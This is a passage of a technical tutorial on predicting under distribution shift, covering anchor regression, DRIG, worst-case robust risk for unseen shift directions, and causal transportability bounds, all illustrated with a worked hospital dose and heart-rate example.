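With equal numbers of patients from the reference hospital and the one that adds two units to every dose, the dose shifts are −1 and +1 from the overall average, so their mean square is 1. The objective is then R₀(b) + γ(1 − b₁)², where R₀ is the risk in the reference hospital, and the robust predictor above minimises it. Setting γ = 4 protects against dose shifts of up to two units on either side of the overall average, which covers any hospital that adds between −1 and 3 units to the reference doses.

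To compute the estimate, we only need to multiply each hospital's average by √γ, leave the patients' deviations from that average unchanged, and run OLS on the result. We cannot use the standard errors from this regression, because the confounding is still present. Econometricians had used algebraically equivalent estimators, called k-class estimators, since the 1950s for a different purpose, to reduce the variance of instrumental-variable estimates.

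In the gene example of the first section, where the true effect is 1, anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a coefficient of about 1.29. When X shifts by 1.8, the expected squared error is 4.28 for anchor regression, 4.66 for OLS and 5 for the causal coefficient.

### When environments also shift the outcome or the confounder

The argument above requires the error to be linear in the shift, but the shift can enter any of the equations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore allow anchors to directly affect the outcome and the hidden confounder, which the assumptions for instrumental variables rule out.

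One hospital in the earlier example adds two units to every dose, and its stressful ward raises every heart rate by one. With data from this hospital and the reference hospital, anchor regression gives (1.5, 1.5) for every γ, so its estimate of the drug's effect is wrong, as it was with the comparison of means. But the anchor predictor does better than the causal predictor at a new hospital that adds four units to every dose and whose ward raises heart rates by two. Its risk there is 0.5, while the causal predictor has an average error of 2 and a risk of 5.

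The guarantee covers only shifts that combine in the same proportion as in training. Dose shifts in training always came with a ward effect, so if a new hospital adds four units to every dose but has a calm ward, the risk of (1.5, 1.5) rises to 4.5. When environments can act on the outcome or the confounder, we therefore have to define seen directions by the shifts to all the variables.

In a simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues where the hidden confounder shifts, the causal coefficient predicts worse than OLS at every shift strength, and worse than anchor regression with γ = 5.

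Bühlmann and Ćevid call the limit of anchor regression for large γ the "diluted causal" parameter. The errors of its predictions have the same distribution under arbitrarily strong shifts in the directions seen during training, provided some predictor has an average error of zero in every training environment. A new study whose environments vary in the same directions would also find the same parameter, even with larger or smaller shifts. When only doses vary, the diluted causal parameter is (1, 1.5). Other researchers could replicate the coefficient of 1.5 in more hospitals of this kind, although it is not the effect of temperature.

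If γ = 0 and the limit for large γ give the same coefficients, every γ in between does too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that these coefficients are then causal and unconfounded, under further conditions such as that an anchor acts directly on every covariate and that separate effects don't cancel exactly. The hospital with the stressful ward shows why these conditions matter, because every γ gives a dose coefficient of 1.5 when the ward effect happens to match the confounding.

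### Outcomes that are censored or ordered

Squared error does not suit every outcome. A study may record only that a patient survived for at least 30 days, or only whether a heart rate was low, normal or high. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, therefore predict the whole distribution of the outcome. They minimise

−(average log-likelihood) + λ · (average squared part of the score residuals that the anchors can predict)

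A score residual measures how much an observation's log-likelihood would change if we added a small constant to the model's linear predictor. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, it is the ordinary residual divided by its standard deviation, and the method reduces to anchor regression with λ = (γ − 1)/2. In a survival model with proportional hazards, it is the event indicator (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) minus the cumulative hazard that the model predicted for that patient.

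The exact link to worst-case risk does not carry over in general. For large λ, Kook and colleagues prove only that the average score residual stays the same when the anchors change, and for continuous anchors they must also assume linearity. Other features of the residuals' distribution may change. The method also does not identify causal effects, even when the anchors are valid instruments.

They illustrate the method with housing prices in 506 Boston census tracts, using the towns as anchors and predicting each town from the other 91. The penalty improved predictions up to a point for the three towns hardest to predict, but worsened them for most others. This is expected, since the method gives up some accuracy in typical environments to do better in unusual ones.

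*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) introduces anchor boosting, a nonlinear version of anchor regression that uses boosted decision trees. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) develops a version based on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

### Using variance shifts as well

Anchor regression reduces to pooled OLS when the training environments differ only in their variances. Suppose the training data come from the reference hospital and the one whose unreliable heating adds variance 3 to temperatures. Both hospitals have the same averages, so the penalty is zero for every predictor, and every positive γ gives the pooled OLS temperature coefficient of 1.2.

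Shen and colleagues address this with a method they call distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which they proposed in 2023 and revised in 2025. Instead of comparing average errors, DRIG compares risks:

R₀(b) + γ · Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b))

The weights ωₑ sum to 1, and R₀ is the risk in the reference environment. (The general definition uses the smallest risk in any training environment, which is the reference risk under the assumption below.)

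If only the covariates shift, this objective is the robust risk for M = γ Σₑ ωₑMₑ, where Mₑ is the second-moment matrix of the shift in environment e. With the heating hospital, equal weights and γ = 10, M allows temperature shifts with second moment 15, and the temperature coefficient falls to 1.03. In a new hospital with a temperature shift of that strength, the risk is 0.73 for DRIG and 1.19 for anchor regression.

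DRIG's advantage over anchor regression can be much larger with many covariates. With two environments, DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if all the variances differ enough, while anchor regression can extend its protection in at most two directions. The two objectives are identical if the environments differ only in their means and all variables are centered at the reference environment's means.

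Like anchor regression, DRIG connects several familiar predictors:

- At γ = 0, it is OLS in the reference environment.
- At γ = 1, it is OLS on the pooled data.
- As γ grows without limit, it approaches β* if the shifts span the covariate space and do not affect the outcome or the confounder. With two environments, the limit is the causal Dantzig.

If only doses vary, the limit is (1, 1.5) again. DRIG then picks the predictor with the lowest risk in the reference environment, among those whose risk gradient there equals the average gradient over all environments.

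DRIG assumes that one environment has the smallest shifts and noise in every direction. More precisely, subtracting its second-moment matrix for the covariates and outcome from that of any other environment must leave a positive semidefinite matrix. DRIG does not otherwise require shifts to be additive, and it allows them to affect the outcome. For example, one of the environments can be a hospital whose patients vary more in severity.

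The doctors who respond twice as strongly to severity violate the assumption. Compared with the reference hospital, E[X1²] rises by 3, E[Y²] by 4 and E[X1Y] by 3.5. Since 3.5² is greater than 3 × 4, some predictors have a lower risk in this hospital than in the reference hospital and others have a higher risk, so neither hospital can serve as the reference. Analysts can discover this from the training data. Shen and colleagues also prove their results under a weaker condition, in which one group of environments has sufficiently stronger shifts than the rest.

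The table compares the methods in their one-covariate example from the first section. The second training environment shifts the covariate by a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Anchor regression and DRIG both use γ = 5. Each entry is the risk, calculated from their equations, for a test shift with a given second moment.

| Predictor | No shift | Second moment 5 | Second moment 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
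| OLS, reference environment | 0.75 | 2.00 | 5.75 |
| OLS, pooled data | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.68 |
| Anchor regression | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| DRIG | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Causal predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression can amplify only the mean shift of 0.5, a small part of the difference between the environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation fits the second environment here and has no parameter to extend its protection to larger shifts. DRIG does better than the causal predictor at a second moment of 5, but not at 20, which is well beyond the shifts that γ = 5 covers.

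### Choosing γ

In both methods, γ sets the size of the shifts protected against relative to those in the training data, so the same γ protects against larger shifts when the training environments differ more. Bühlmann and Ćevid explain that γ = 5 protects against shifts √5, or about 2.2, times as large as those observed. Someone who expects shifts at new hospitals to be up to three times as large as those among the training hospitals would set γ to 9.

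With enough environments, we can also leave out one at a time, fit the predictor on the rest, and choose the γ whose worst risk across the left-out environments is smallest. But this tests γ only on differences that exist among the training environments. It isn't possible with two hospitals, because leaving one out means the other has nothing to be compared with.

For continuous anchors, Bühlmann suggests choosing γ through a quantile of the expected squared error, which varies with the value of the anchor. If all variables are jointly Gaussian, anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95% quantile of this expected error, because 3.84 is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. This interpretation needs no causal model, but it describes variation within the training population rather than new shifts.

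An error in γ increases the risk more in one direction than in the other. The next table gives risks in the running example when we choose the predictor for one strength of dose shift and the shift at the new hospital has a different strength.

| Chosen γ | Dose coefficient | No shift | Second moment 4 | Second moment 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
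| 4 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Choosing too large a γ raises the risk by at most 0.25, but choosing too small a γ can raise it without limit. This favours a large γ when we know little about future shifts, although the 0.25 bound would be higher if dose were more strongly confounded.

With limited data, a very large γ can also make the estimates imprecise, because the predictor then depends almost entirely on differences between environments, which may be small. In an analysis of gene activity, Bühlmann and Ćevid therefore used γ = 16 rather than letting γ go to infinity.

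A single γ scales the protected set without changing its shape. Suppose the training shifts had second moment 1 for doses and 0.01 for temperatures. Protecting against a temperature shift with second moment 1 then requires γ = 100, which also protects against dose shifts with second moment 100. If separate environments shifted the two covariates, giving those environments different weights ωₑ can help. DRIG's adaptive versions use data from the new environment to set γ or to replace it with a matrix.

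### Comparison with distance-based robustness

Other robust methods protect against every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. They need no environment labels, work with data from a single hospital, and cover changes that the linear model rules out, such as a different effect of the drug. But Shen and colleagues object that protecting against one distant environment requires a large radius, which also includes many unlikely distributions.

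We can see the cost in the running example by using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which we would have to move patients' values to turn one distribution into another. Adding two units to every dose also raises every heart rate by two, so the second hospital is √8, or about 2.83, from the reference hospital. The largest risk over all distributions within that distance is

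(√R₀(b) + 2.83 · √(1 + b₁² + b₂²))²

The second term grows with the coefficients, so the method shrinks them towards zero, whereas anchor regression and DRIG move them towards values that keep predictions accurate under the training shifts. The minimiser, about (0.25, 0.25), has a risk of 3.6 in the reference hospital and 5.9 in the second, while the robust predictor (1.1, 1.5) has risks of 0.66 and 0.70.

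The distance-based predictor does so badly because it also has to guard against hospitals where heart rates rise in exactly the patients whose rates it already underestimates. No change in dosing could produce this pattern. A smaller radius would make the predictor less cautious, but would no longer include the second hospital. (The result also depends on the units, because the distance adds squared changes in dose, temperature and heart rate.)

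But the ball does include temperature shifts. If temperatures never shifted in training, anchor regression and DRIG keep the temperature coefficient at 1.5 no matter how large γ is.

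## Prediction when the shift takes a new direction

Suppose the training hospitals differ only in their doses, and a new hospital has unreliable heating that shifts its patients' temperatures. Anchor regression and DRIG give temperature a weight of 1.5, which is safe in the new hospital only if it equals the true effect of temperature. The training data can't determine that effect.

Kostin and colleagues ask how well any predictor can do in this situation, using a framework they presented at NeurIPS in 2024 and extended in 2025. They judge a predictor b by its worst-case robust risk, the largest robust risk over all causal models that fit the training data. The lowest value any b can reach is the best guarantee available from the training distributions, even with unlimited data.

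### Why the effects need a bound

If the true effect of temperature is β₂ and a predictor gives temperature the weight b₂, a temperature shift with second moment γ′ adds γ′(β₂ − b₂)² to the risk. The training data don't bound β₂, so for any γ′ > 0 the worst-case robust risk is infinite for every predictor and can't be used to rank them.

Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst knows a number C that is at least as large as ‖β*‖, the length of the causal parameter (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). The training data already fix the part of β* in the seen directions, written βˢ. This leaves at most

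C_ker = √(C² − ‖βˢ‖²)

for the length of the unseen part.

In the running example, ‖β*‖ is √2. Suppose the analyst doesn't know this and assumes that ‖β*‖ is at most √5. The data fix the effect of the dose at 1, so βˢ = (1, 0) and C_ker = √(5 − 1) = 2. The effect of temperature can then be anything from −2 to 2.

### The formula for the worst-case robust risk

The analyst also has to specify which shifts to guard against, using a matrix M = γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ. M_seen describes shifts within the seen directions. The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unseen directions in which shifts may occur, and γ′ bounds the second moment of the shift along each direction in that span. In the running example, M_seen has a 1 for the dose and zeros elsewhere, and R is the temperature axis.

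This form has no terms that link seen and unseen shifts, so it covers a combined shift only if γ and γ′ are larger than each shift alone would require. A hospital that raises both dose and temperature by one unit falls outside the set with γ = γ′ = 1, but inside the set with γ = γ′ = 2.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the worst-case robust risk of b as

R₀(b) + γ(βˢ − b)ᵀM_seen(βˢ − b) + γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)²

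In their slides, Kostin and colleagues call the three parts the reference risk, the invariance term and the non-identifiability term. The invariance term penalises weights that differ from the causal effects in the seen directions. The reference risk and the invariance term together make up the robust risk of the previous section.

The non-identifiability term is new. In it, ‖Rᵀb‖ is the total weight the predictor places on the unseen directions that may shift. Let u be the unseen part of the causal parameter in some model that fits the data. A shift in the unseen directions adds at most γ′‖Rᵀ(u − b)‖² to the risk, and the other two parts of the risk do not depend on u, so the worst model is the one whose u is farthest from the predictor's weights in those directions. The possible values of u fill a ball of radius C_ker around zero, and the farthest point is on the opposite side from b, at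 a distance of C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖.

For the running example, the formula becomes

0.5 + (b₁ − 1.5)² + (b₂ − 1.5)² + γ(1 − b₁)² + γ′(2 + |b₂|)²

For any positive b₂, the worst model is the one in which each unit of fever slows the heart by 2, while the hidden inflammation that causes the fever speeds it up by 3.5 through other routes.

The formula also shows why the best achievable risk levels off as shifts grow in seen directions but not in unseen ones. As γ grows, the predictor can remove the dose shift from its error by moving b₁ towards 1, which adds at most 0.25 to the risk. No weight is known to do the same for temperature. For any b₂, at least one of −2 and 2 is two or more units away, so the shift can add at least 4γ′. In general, the best achievable risk is at least C_ker²γ′ plus a term that doesn't depend on γ′.

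### When the best predictor ignores temperature

Suppose doses do not shift at all in the new hospital, so γ = 0. The best weight on the dose is then the OLS weight, 1.5. The best weight on temperature is

(1.5 − 2γ′)/(1 + γ′) if γ′ is below 0.75, and zero otherwise.

The value 0.75 comes from comparing two effects of raising b₂ from 0 to a very small weight δ. This reduces the reference risk by about 3δ, because temperature helps to predict heart rate in the reference hospital, but increases the non-identifiability term by about 4γ′δ. When γ′ exceeds 0.75, the increase outweighs the reduction, so b₂ stays at zero. The non-identifiability term grows in proportion to δ because its expansion contains |b₂| as well as b₂². With b₂² alone, the weight would shrink but never reach zero. The lasso sets coefficients to exactly zero for the same reason, since its penalty also uses absolute values.

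The table gives worst-case robust risks for γ = 0. Its last row is the lowest value that any predictor can reach.

| Predictor | γ′ = 0 | γ′ = 0.25 | γ′ = 0.5 | γ′ = 0.75 | γ′ = 1 | γ′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS from the reference environment, (1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 | 3.56 | 6.63 | 9.69 | 12.75 | 25.00 |
| True causal coefficients, (1, 1) | 1.00 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 7.75 | 10.00 | 19.00 |
| Temperature ignored, (1.5, 0) | 2.75 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 10.75 |
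| Best weight on temperature | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best achievable | 0.50 | 2.95 | 4.58 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 10.75 |

Even the true causal coefficients have a worst-case robust risk of 10 at γ′ = 1. Their actual risk is 1 under any shift, but an analyst who guessed them could not know that the guess was correct.

The best achievable risk initially rises with a slope of (2 + 1.5)² = 12.25, the same as for OLS. The slope then falls as the predictor's weight on temperature shrinks to zero, and stays at 4 from γ′ = 0.75 onwards.

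Theorem 3.1 also gives a general threshold above which ignoring the unseen directions is optimal:

(κ + 1) · ‖RRᵀcˢ‖ / C_ker

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and cˢ is the confounding covariance in the model where the unseen part of the causal parameter is zero. In the running example, κ = 1 and cˢ = (0.5, 1.5), so the threshold is 2 × 1.5/2 = 1.5. This threshold is sufficient but not necessary, since the exact one is 0.75. Below the threshold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the best achievable risk, which can be loose. At γ′ = 0.5, the bound is 2.5, while the best achievable risk is 4.58.

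When covariates are correlated, the threshold can be too low. Suppose temperature has no effect and no confounding of its own, but is correlated with a confounded dose. The second entry of cˢ can then be zero, which makes the threshold zero. But OLS gives temperature a nonzero weight, and a tiny risk of temperature shifts is no reason to discard it. Minimising the worst-case robust risk numerically is safer, and it is easy because the function is convex.

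Ignoring an unseen direction can require changing the weights on the remaining covariates as well as deleting one. If the noise terms of dose and temperature had a correlation of 0.5, OLS in the reference hospital would give each a weight of 1.33. The predictor that ignores temperature would give dose a weight of 2, because dose would also capture part of temperature's contribution through their correlation.

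Sometimes there is no trade-off. Suppose the training hospitals had always raised dose and temperature together by equal amounts. The unseen direction is the one in which dose rises while temperature falls. The reference OLS predictor gives dose and temperature equal weights of 1.5, so it has no weight in that direction and is the best predictor for γ = 0 and every γ′.

### What the guarantee costs

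At γ′ = 1, ignoring temperature reduces the worst-case robust risk from 12.75 to 6.75, but it increases the actual risk. The true effect of temperature is 1, so under a temperature shift of this size, reference OLS has a risk of 0.75 and the predictor that ignores temperature has a risk of 3.75. If the new hospital is just like the reference hospital, the risks are 0.5 and 2.75.

The analyst therefore nearly halves the guaranteed maximum risk but makes the actual risk five times as high. For shifts with second moment 1, ignoring temperature gives the lower risk only if temperature's effect is negative, meaning that fever slows the heart. In the limit of arbitrarily large shifts, ignoring temperature gives the lower risk whenever the effect is below 0.75, which is half the OLS weight.

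### Anchor regression and pooled OLS

Corollary 3.2 of the paper applies the same formula to existing methods. Anchor regression minimises the first two parts of the worst-case robust risk but leaves out the non-identifiability term, so it is optimal at γ′ = 0. As γ′ increases, its worst-case robust risk grows at the rate (C_ker + w)², where w is the size of its weights in the unseen directions that may shift. The same formula gives the rate for pooled OLS, with w calculated from its own weights. Above the threshold, the lowest achievable worst-case robust risk grows only at the rate C_ker². Kostin and colleagues show that DRIG has the same weakness as these methods.

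In the running example, let the dose shifts in the new hospital have strength γ = 4, and measure them from the overall average as in the previous section. Anchor regression then gives (1.1, 1.5) and pooled OLS gives (1.25, 1.5). Their worst-case robust risks are:

| Predictor | γ′ = 0 | γ′ = 0.25 | γ′ = 0.75 | γ′ = 1 | γ′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OLS | 0.81 | 3.88 | 10.00 | 13.06 | 25.31 |
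| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 9.89 | 12.95 | 25.20 |
| Best achievable | 0.70 | 3.15 | 5.95 | 6.95 | 10.95 |

Anchor regression keeps its advantage of 0.11 over pooled OLS, but this is tiny compared with how much temperature shifts can worsen predictions. Someone comparing the two methods in hospitals with new kinds of shifts could easily conclude that anchor regression has no benefit.

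Anchor regression can even do worse than OLS. Suppose again that the noise terms of dose and temperature have a correlation of 0.5. Reference OLS then gives temperature a weight of 1.33 and pooled OLS 1.43, and anchor regression approaches 1.5 as γ grows. As it stops relying on the confounded part of the dose, it uses temperature to make up for the lost information. Protection against dose shifts thus leaves it more exposed to temperature shifts, with a slope of up to 12.25 instead of 11.8 for pooled OLS. (With other correlations and confounding, the weight on temperature can also fall.)

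### Estimation and simulated data

To compute the worst-case robust predictor from samples, Kostin and colleagues first estimate the seen directions from differences between the environments' second-moment matrices. They estimate βˢ by running anchor regression or DRIG with a very large γ and keeping only the component of the result in the seen directions. They then minimise the sum of the three parts. If every training environment contains shifts, the analyst can choose any of them as the reference, and γ and γ′ bound shifts relative to that environment.

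They prove that the estimated predictor approaches the correct one as the samples grow, provided the estimates of the directions and of βˢ also approach their true values. For the directions, the analyst must know how many really shifted or discard those where the estimated shift is small.

Their simulations had 15 covariates and seven training environments, including a reference environment. The other six had random mean shifts of length 1, so six directions were seen and nine unseen. The causal parameter had length 10. Its component in the seen directions was random. To make the causal parameter as harmful as possible, its component in the unseen directions pointed opposite to the weights that OLS picks up through the noise.

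In one set of tests, the new environment shifted only in seen directions, with γ ranging from 0 to 10. The error of OLS rose linearly with γ, while the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off. In the other set, γ was fixed at 40, and shifts also occurred in two of the unseen directions, with γ′ ranging from 0 to 2. All three errors then rose linearly, but much more steeply for anchor regression and OLS than for the worst-case robust predictor, whose error stayed close to the theoretical lower bound.

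These results confirm that the formula works in finite samples when the analyst knows the right γ and γ′. They can't show how often real causal effects are this unfavourable, because the simulated effects were chosen to be unfavourable. The paper also tests the methods on gene activity measurements, where the effects are not set by design.

### Choosing the bound on β*

The data provide little help in choosing C. They can rule out values less than the length of βˢ, but no training distribution can show that a value is large enough.

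The choice of C affects the guarantee more than the predictor. In the running example, ignoring temperature is optimal once γ′ reaches 1.5/C_ker. If the analyst allows temperature effects of up to 3 in either direction instead of 2, this threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If she allows effects of up to 10, it falls to 0.15. At γ′ = 1 she would choose (1.5, 0) in all three cases, but the guaranteed maximum would be 6.75, 11.75 or 102.75. An analyst who cautiously chooses a large C will therefore ignore temperature at smaller values of γ′, and her guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

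The bound also depends on the covariates' units. If the hospital recorded temperature in units half as large, every temperature coefficient would be half as large, and the same C = √5 would allow effects twice as large per original unit. An analyst should put the covariates on scales where equally large coefficients are about equally plausible.

A bound on the length of β* allows positive and negative effects equally, which is why the best predictor ends up at zero. Suppose doctors know that fever does not slow the heart, so the effect of temperature lies between 0 and 2. With γ = 0 and γ′ = 1, the best weight on temperature is 1, and the worst-case robust risk is 1.75 instead of 6.75. The actual risk of this predictor in the running example is 0.75, no higher than that of OLS. When γ′ is large, the best weight is the midpoint of the possible effects, which is zero only if the analyst doesn't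 know the sign. Analysts are often more likely to know the sign than the length of β*, and here knowing the sign removes most of the extra risk that comes with the guarantee.

### If the outcome or the confounder shifts

The theorem covers only shifts of the covariates. Suppose instead that temperatures in the new hospital shift, with second moment 1, because its patients differ in how inflamed they are. OLS then keeps the risk of 0.5 it had when severity shifted, while the predictor that ignores temperature has a risk of 5.

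The guarantee can also fail. If a hospital raises every temperature by one unit and its stressful ward directly adds 3 to every heart rate, the predictor (1.5, 0) has an average error of 4 and a risk of 18.75, above the guaranteed maximum of 6.75.

Violations during training cause errors earlier, when the causal parameters are identified. When the hospital with higher doses also had a stressful ward, the data seemed to identify the effect of the dose as 1.5. An analyst with C = √5 would then calculate C_ker as 1.66 instead of 2, and her guarantee would be based on the wrong set of models.

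### Linearity

Kostin and colleagues name linearity as their main limitation. In the linear model, a direction is either seen or unseen, and observing one shift along a direction reveals the effect of shifts of any size along it. In a nonlinear model, a seen direction can have unseen regions. For example, if a drug's effect flattens out at high doses, data from a hospital that adds two units don't determine what happens when another adds ten. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues prove conditions under which robust prediction is possible in nonlinear models with hidden variables, along with matching impossibility results. Their method assumes that the function continues linearly outside the range of the data.

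Later work has relaxed linearity for the shifts that training contained. Berarducci and colleagues need neither a linear causal model nor a reference environment, and they allow the outcome to change. They describe two training environments by the second moments of all the variables, and prove an exact worst-case risk over every distribution whose second-moment matrix is at most

(average of the two matrices) + (γ/2) · (a positive version of their difference)

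This protection doesn't extend to new directions. If temperature has a second moment of 1 in both training hospitals, the difference for temperature is zero, so the limit stays at 1 for every γ. A new hospital with any added temperature variation is outside the protected set. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* also builds its protected set from the training shifts. It emphasizes the rare, large ones more, but still gives no protection in directions where no training environment shifted.

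### Is the worst case the right target?

Kostin and colleagues defend the worst-case criterion for safety-critical uses, but accept that someone with a probabilistic model of future environments might aim for good performance in a typical one. As a compromise, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes finding a predictor that performs well with a chosen probability over environments, such as 90%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adopts the same idea because guarding against arbitrary environments is impossible. But this criterion needs a distribution over environments. If temperatures never shifted in training, the data don't show how a predictor's risk would vary across hospitals where they do, so the analyst would have to assume a distribution for the unknown effect.

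If she considers every temperature effect between −2 and 2 equally likely, the weight with the lowest average risk is 1.5/(1 + γ′), which shrinks as γ′ grows but never reaches zero.

Another criterion is minimax regret, which *CVaR anchor regression* describes as a way to avoid focusing too much on environments that are hard for every predictor. Regret is the difference between a predictor's risk in an environment and the lowest risk any predictor could have there. Under the worst model for OLS at γ′ = 1, where temperature has an effect of −2, even the best predictor has a risk of 6.63. Regret subtracts this unavoidable part, which the worst-case robust risk includes. The weight that minimises the largest regret is again 1.5/(1 + γ′).

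The table compares three weights on temperature at γ′ = 1, with a weight of 1.5 on the dose.

| Criterion | Weight 1.5 (OLS) | Weight 0.75 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robust risk | 12.75 | 8.63 | 6.75 |
| Average risk, all effects from −2 to 2 equally likely | 4.08 | 2.96 | 4.08 |
| Largest regret | 6.13 | 2.00 | 6.13 |
| Risk under the true effect of 1 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 3.75 |

Only the worst-case criterion favours ignoring temperature altogether. Giving temperature half its OLS weight raises the guaranteed maximum risk from 6.75 to 8.63, but under the true effect its risk is less than a third of the risk of ignoring temperature. The half weight is therefore easier to defend for an analyst who wants good forecasts and is unsure about the effect of temperature, but doesn't have to guarantee a maximum error.

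## What a causal graph implies without assuming linear effects

The guarantees in the last two sections assume that effects are linear or that shifts are limited in size. But doctors may know only that a drug's dose affects heart rate, that the severity of illness affects both, and that the next hospital may set its doses differently. A causal graph can express this knowledge without specifying the form of any effect.

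### Selection diagrams

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a double-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden confounder. A variable's mechanism is the function that sets its value and the distribution of that function's noise input. A selection diagram adds selection nodes to the graph, which point to every variable whose mechanism may differ between a training environment and the new one.

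In the running example, arrows run from dose and temperature to heart rate. Double-headed arrows between each covariate and heart rate represent severity and inflammation. A selection node on dose means that the new hospital may use any dosing rule, including one where doctors respond twice as strongly to severity, a case the linear model excluded. A selection node on heart rate would allow for a stressful ward.

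*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) explains that if no selection node points to a variable, the analyst assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments.

A quantity is transportable if the training distributions and the selection diagram determine its value in the new environment. For example, suppose a classifier uses the dose to predict whether a patient's heart rate will be high, there is no hidden confounding, and hospitals differ only in how they set doses. The classifier's error rate at each dose is then the same at every hospital. Suppose it is wrong for 5% of patients on a low dose and 20% on a high dose. If the new hospital gives each dose to half its patients, the overall error rate there is 12.5%. If we don't know how the new hospital sets doses, the overall error rate isn't transportable, but it can't exceed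 20%.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a quantity partially transportable if we can compute an upper bound on it that holds for every collection of causal models that generates the training distributions and agrees with the diagram. When the quantity is a predictor's risk, the lowest such bound corresponds to the worst-case robust risk in the linear model.

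### Why an effect of the outcome can be the best predictor

Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example in which all variables are binary. The outcome Y equals 1 if an odd number of its ten observed causes equal 1, except that a hidden variable flips the result 20% of the time. The covariate W records whether a flip occurred, and is almost always right in the two training environments but no better than chance in the new one. The covariate Z, an effect of Y, copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. Selection nodes point to the ten causes and to W, but not to Y or Z.

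The table gives the error rates the paper reports for three classifiers. The last column is the highest error rate the diagram allows, calculated from the example's equations.

| Classifier uses | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | nearly 100% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
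| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% | nearly 10% |

(The equations imply slightly different rates of 1%, 2% and 50% for the first classifier and 4.5%, 5% and 5% for the last.)

The first classifier uses W to undo the flips, so it fails when W stops recording them correctly. The causal classifier has no information about the flips, so it is wrong whenever one occurs. Predicting from Z works better because Z copies the outcome after any flip and so contains information that the causes lack. Z's mechanism is also the same in every environment. When Z copies W instead, W still matches Y about half the time, which leaves an error rate of about 5%.

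In a less favourable environment, W could nearly always be the opposite of the outcome. The classifier that uses Z would then be wrong nearly every time Z copied W, or about 10% of the time. This is still half the causal classifier's error rate.

The bedside alarms from the hospital example can be useful for the same reason. If every monitor has the same settings, the alarms can partly indicate how the hidden variables affected a patient's heart rate. Invariant causal prediction is designed to leave out such a variable.

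### Listing every possible response

To calculate a worst case in general, we would have to consider every causal model that fits, with every possible hidden confounder. For discrete variables, a finite list is enough, as Balke and Pearl showed in 1997 for a related problem.

Suppose X is whether a patient receives a drug intended to slow the heart, and Y is whether the patient's heart rate is high. X affects Y, and a hidden confounder affects both. However complicated the hidden variables are, each patient has one of four response types:

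- Y is 0 with or without the drug
- Y is 1 with or without the drug
- Y equals X
- Y is the opposite of X

Each patient is also either treated or untreated, which makes eight combinations of treatment and response type, and a canonical model assigns a probability to each. If doctors tend to treat patients of a particular response type, treatment and response type are correlated, and this correlation represents the confounding.

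The selection diagram can then be written as a set of equations. In an example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the new environment shares the mechanism for Y with the first training environment and the mechanism for X with the second. Each response type must therefore have the same frequency in the new environment as in the first, and treatment must have the same frequency as in the second. The models of the training environments must also reproduce the observed data. Finding the highest error rate a classifier can have under these constraints is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this method gives the lowest valid bound for discrete variables.

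The bound can still be too weak to use. In the example, 72% of patients in the first environment are treated and have a normal heart rate, and 18% are untreated and have a high one. The other two combinations account for about 5% each. A classifier that predicts a high heart rate only for untreated patients is wrong 9.5% of the time, so the drug appears to work.

But the same data also fit a model in which the drug has no effect on 90% of patients. In this model, the 72% would have had a normal heart rate and the 18% a high one whether or not they took the drug, and doctors happened to treat the first group. In the new environment, 14% of patients receive the drug. If they all come from the group whose heart rate is always high, the classifier is wrong for about 96% of patients, while random guessing would be wrong for about 50%.

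Data from a second dosing rule could reveal the drug's effect in the linear model, but they don't help here because the diagram allows the drug to work differently in the second environment.

### Searching for the worst environment and the best predictor

A binary variable with k binary causes has 2^(2^k) response types, so with ten causes, as in the earlier example, it has 2^1024.

Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore also use neural causal models, in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Variables with a common hidden confounder share some of this noise. If two environments share a mechanism, their models use the same network weights for it. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, adjusts the weights to maximize the predictor's risk in the new environment while keeping the models fitted to the training data.

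Neural-TR first divides the variables into groups connected by hidden confounding. If a training environment shares all of a group's mechanisms with the new environment, Neural-TR uses the training environment's data to estimate, once, how the group responds to its causes. It searches only over the remaining groups.

A second algorithm, causal robust optimisation (CRO), uses this search to choose a predictor:

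1. Start with any predictor.
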